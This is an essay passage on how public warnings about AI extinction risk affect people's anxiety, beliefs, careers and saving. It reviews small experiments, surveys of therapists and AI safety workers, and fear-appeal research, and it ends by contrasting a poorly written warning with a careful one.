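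Only one of these experiments measured anxiety, and it was one of the smallest. *Moltbook* is a website on which AI agents post and reply to one another with little human involvement. Soon after it appeared, 170 Americans in the study *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* read a short article about either this kind of site or uses of AI that serve people. Those who read about the AI-only site saw AI as more of a threat to human existence, and their general anxiety about AI followed a similar pattern. The effect came mainly from people who used AI tools heavily, but with so few participants, a difference between subgroups could easily be due to chance. The other article may also have reassured its readers, which would exaggerate the effect of the first.

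The fifth study took place at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a talk, spoke with the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin and took audience questions. The event lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers, just before and just after, to the question of how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

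The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people chose from seven broad ranges, so a median can jump 20 points when a few people move up by one range. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. They also became considerably more confident after an hour, though specialists have disagreed about the question for years. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and some may have wanted to agree with the speaker.

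| Study | People | What they read or heard | What they reported | Distress | Later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zurich | 10,800 | Headlines | Concern about extinction and present harms | None reported | None reported |
| Johanna | 1,200 | An article | Size of the risk, support for policies | Emotions while reading | None reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Campaign messages | Response to each theme | None reported | None reported |
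| *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* | 170 | An article | Threat from AI | General anxiety about AI | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | A talk and discussion | Probability, confidence, priority | None | None |
| Daniel and colleagues | 37 | *The Day After* | Mood | Anxiety, depression, hostility | Three days, for 19 people |

The five experiments on AI show that warnings can change what people believe for at least a few minutes. None of them shows whether warnings cause lasting distress, such as poor sleep a week later. The small 1983 study tells us more about that than all five experiments, even though half its participants were missing.

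If a long-running health survey happened to be interviewing people in September 2026, researchers may still be able to learn something about the effect of Coxon's post by comparing people who answered shortly before it with those who answered shortly after. The evidence on nuclear fear suggests that the most likely pattern is a brief rise in anxiety for most readers and a longer one for a minority who were already anxious. Social media may prolong both, because a feed, unlike a film, doesn't end after two hours.

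### What therapists have seen

Coleman quotes Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist, as telling *The New York Times* that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" and that even clients outside the technology industry were affected. Her account is good evidence that some people take this fear to a therapist, but it can't show how many do. Her practice is in the part of America with the most AI workers, and a journalist writing about AI anxiety is unlikely to quote a therapist who hasn't noticed any. Coleman also writes that the number of anxious clients will probably rise exponentially, but doesn't say how many there are now.

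Surveys by companies that sell therapy call for more caution. In September 2026 the Seattle television station KIRO 7 published *Survey*, which reported that one in four Americans were anxious about AI. Thriveworks, a therapy company, ran the survey, and the article appears to come from the page where the company offers help with AI anxiety. One in four may be about right, but "anxious about AI" needn't mean anxious about catastrophe, and Thriveworks benefits if readers decide that they have a condition.

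### People who hear the warnings every day

If warnings about extinction do lasting damage, the damage should be clearest in people who think about such risks for work. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on AI risk, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. He described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most aged 25 to 45.

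Very few respondents appeared to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. But 52 per cent said psychological difficulties at least moderately harmed their effectiveness, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. The most common complaints were trouble switching off after work (68 per cent), feeling like an impostor (60), burnout (59), guilt (56) and anxiety or worry (54). Only 22 per cent reported fear of death, the complaint most obviously connected with extinction.

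Apart from fear of death, the problems on that list are common in many demanding jobs. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of mental-health concerns related to their work. In a study of Australian doctoral students, 42 per cent often felt like impostors. Early-career academics are known for being unhappy, so their resemblance to people in AI safety is not reassuring, but it does suggest that insecure jobs, long hours and clever colleagues could account for much of the distress, without any fear of catastrophe. Jobs in AI safety are often insecure too, since many people enter the field through fellowships that last only a few months. In a small survey of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in the field or hoped to, nearly three-quarters felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes, and their biggest obstacles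 were a shortage of local jobs and of mentors.

Still, the subject probably contributes to burnout. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* quotes a programme manager who thought that people burned out even when their hours weren't the longest, because the moral stakes made it hard to stop. Someone who believes her work makes extinction slightly less likely can always find a reason to stay another hour. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said that learning about the danger at first felt exciting and gave her a sense of purpose, which Greenberg thought was common. A parent who only reads the warnings gets the fear without the sense of purpose or the colleagues.

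Surveys of workers can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the job, and people with strong feelings about their mental health were probably the most willing to answer. Comparing AI safety researchers with people who do similar work on a harmless subject, under similar contracts, would help separate the two effects.

### Savings, study and children

A warning can also do harm by persuading people to abandon their plans. Psychotherapists who treat people in AI safety describe clients who no longer see the point of ordinary decisions. In one illustrative case, an engineer at a company that works on ageing expects AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing by itself, so he leaves his job, then wonders whether to bother investing, exercising or flossing. A father of two small children has written that he feels he brought them into the world just in time for the apocalypse.

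A former student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Forbes* in 2025 that she had left because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for an AI safety organisation. Rodriguez said that some of her colleagues must decide whether to delay having children or not have any, but the reason she gave was that the next few years might be the most important of their careers. These accounts don't show how many people have changed their lives because of a warning about AI, and no survey seems to have measured it.

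During the Cold War, economists studied whether fear of nuclear war made people save less. Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved less when the Doomsday Clock was closer to midnight, and that people in countries where more of the public expected a world war also tended to save less. Both findings are correlations across a handful of years or countries, and many other things affect saving. As the Cold War was ending, Slemrod and Bruce Russett surveyed individual Americans and found that those who believed nuclear war had become less likely tended to save more.

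The closest evidence on decisions about having children concerns climate change. About four in ten of the young people in Hickman's ten-country survey said they were hesitant to have children. That is easy to say at 20, and it may have little to do with whether they have children later.

Even a frightening estimate seldom justifies abandoning long-term plans. Someone who accepts a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years should also accept a 90 per cent chance that she will still need a pension, a qualification and healthy teeth. She might reasonably save a little less or take a long-postponed holiday. People who publish estimates of extinction risk rarely explain this, though they could do so in one sentence.

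### Fear with something to do, and fear without

In the 1960s Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave students at Yale booklets about tetanus, some of them with alarming pictures and descriptions. Students who read the alarming booklets said they were keener to be vaccinated, but were no more likely to do it. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked on it, and advice to work out when they could go. Of these, 28 per cent got the vaccination, compared with 3 per cent of students who received only a booklet.

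According to Kim Witte's 1992 theory of fear messages, which explains results like this, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge whether anything they could do would work. People who expect it to work try to deal with the danger, while those who don't try to deal with their fear, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning was exaggerated. Witte and Mike Allen reviewed the experiments in 2000 and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they came with a convincing remedy, and provoked the most defensiveness when they didn't.

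Later reviewers have disagreed about how much the remedy matters. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined experiments with more than 27,000 people in total and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on average. The effect was about twice as large when the message told people what they could do, but messages without a remedy still had a small effect, and fear did not backfire under any condition they tested. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) used much stricter criteria for including experiments. In the few that qualified, threats changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something effective. The strict review has very little data, and the broad one includes many studies of intentions rather than behaviour. Both reviews favour including a remedy, so the open question is only whether fear alone has a small effect or none.

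These experiments were mostly about things like vaccines, smoking and condoms, where people can protect themselves by acting alone. Nobody can direct people to a health centre for protection from AI. A letter to a legislator helps only if many other people write too, and the writer will probably never learn whether it helped. Still, Johanna's readers were more willing to support regulation when they thought it would work, as Witte's theory predicts.

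The White House made a similar complaint about *The Day After*. David Gergen, its communications director, said the film dealt with what would happen in a nuclear war but not with the more important question of how to prevent one. Gergen had a stake in the answer, since the administration wanted people to say "deterrence". But he was right that the film left viewers to find a remedy for themselves, so the sense of helplessness that Schofield and Pavelchak measured is unsurprising.

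### Should insiders publish frightening numbers?

The most humane argument against public warnings about AI is that they may only distress readers who can't affect the outcome, and spoil some of the years they have left. Doctors can test people for the gene that causes Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, long before symptoms appear. They offer counselling first and let the person decide, and most people at risk choose not to know. Nobody who opened X in September 2026 was given a similar choice about AI warnings.

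Unlike a gene, the risk of extinction from AI depends on what companies and governments do. Each reader has almost no influence over them, but readers together have a good deal, which they can't use if nobody tells them about the risk. The comparison is a strong argument for warning people carefully, particularly where children will see the warning, but a weak argument for not warning them at all.

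Some critics regard the alarm as marketing, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Ball blames the industry for the story, and Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic was expected to offer shares to the public. Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon, who had given up his job. It is also hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which could put investors off. The charge is more plausible about companies in general, which can gain from sounding dangerous as long as they also sound in control. A commercial motive doesn't show that a warning is false, but readers who suspect one have a reason to look for sources with nothing to sell.

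The main argument for speaking out is that people have a right to know about a serious risk that others are imposing on them. A safety engineer who believed that a dam had a one in ten chance of failing should warn the town downstream, even if many residents slept badly afterwards and a few thought he was wrong. If he kept quiet to spare them, he would be deciding for them that they were better off uninformed. In 1983 officials and doctors expected a panic, but the audience was mostly thoughtful, so fear of the public's reaction is a poor reason for secrecy.

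Someone giving a warning may also aim to frighten people, since some fear is a fitting response to a real danger. But it would be wrong to aim for more fear than the evidence supports in order to make people easier to mobilise, even for a good cause, because that uses their distress as a tool.

On balance, insiders who hold such estimates should publish them. The public has a right to know the estimate and the reasons for it, and insiders who have given both have mostly satisfied that right. Repeating "10 per cent" every day gives regular readers no new information and can keep upsetting them.

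Insiders also owe their audience more explanation than an ordinary commentator does, because laypeople can't check what they say. A good warning names the event and the period, and makes clear that the number is a judgement and that other informed people disagree. It gives readers something to do that might really help. Here is a bad one, of a kind that spread widely in September:

An alarming post about AI might say that the people building it know there is at least a 10% chance it will kill everyone, including the reader's children, and that they have no plan. It might add that prepping won't save anyone, and urge readers to wake up and share the post.

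Someone with Hubinger's views could write this instead:

> I work on AI safety, and I think there is more than a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. That is my judgement, since nobody can measure the chance, and some careful forecasters have put it well below 1 per cent this century. I'm afraid of the far more capable systems that companies, including mine, are trying to build before anyone knows how to control them, not of the chatbot on your phone. I'd worry less if outside inspectors had to test those systems and could stop a company from going ahead. If you agree, I hope you'll tell the people who represent you. Your children are still much more likely than not to grow up, so it makes sense to keep saving for them. You don't need to follow this every day. I'll write again if I change my mind.

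The first version presents an opinion as knowledge by using the word "know", gives no time period, and mentions only one protective action, which it says won't work. The second gives the same estimate and should still frighten people, but it is more than four times as long and would probably reach far fewer of them. A writer with room for only two sentences could keep the time period, the word "judgement" and the request to contact a representative.

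Nobody has tested two warnings like these against each other. A cheap experiment could do it if the researchers asked people about their sleep as well as their opinions, and asked again a month later.
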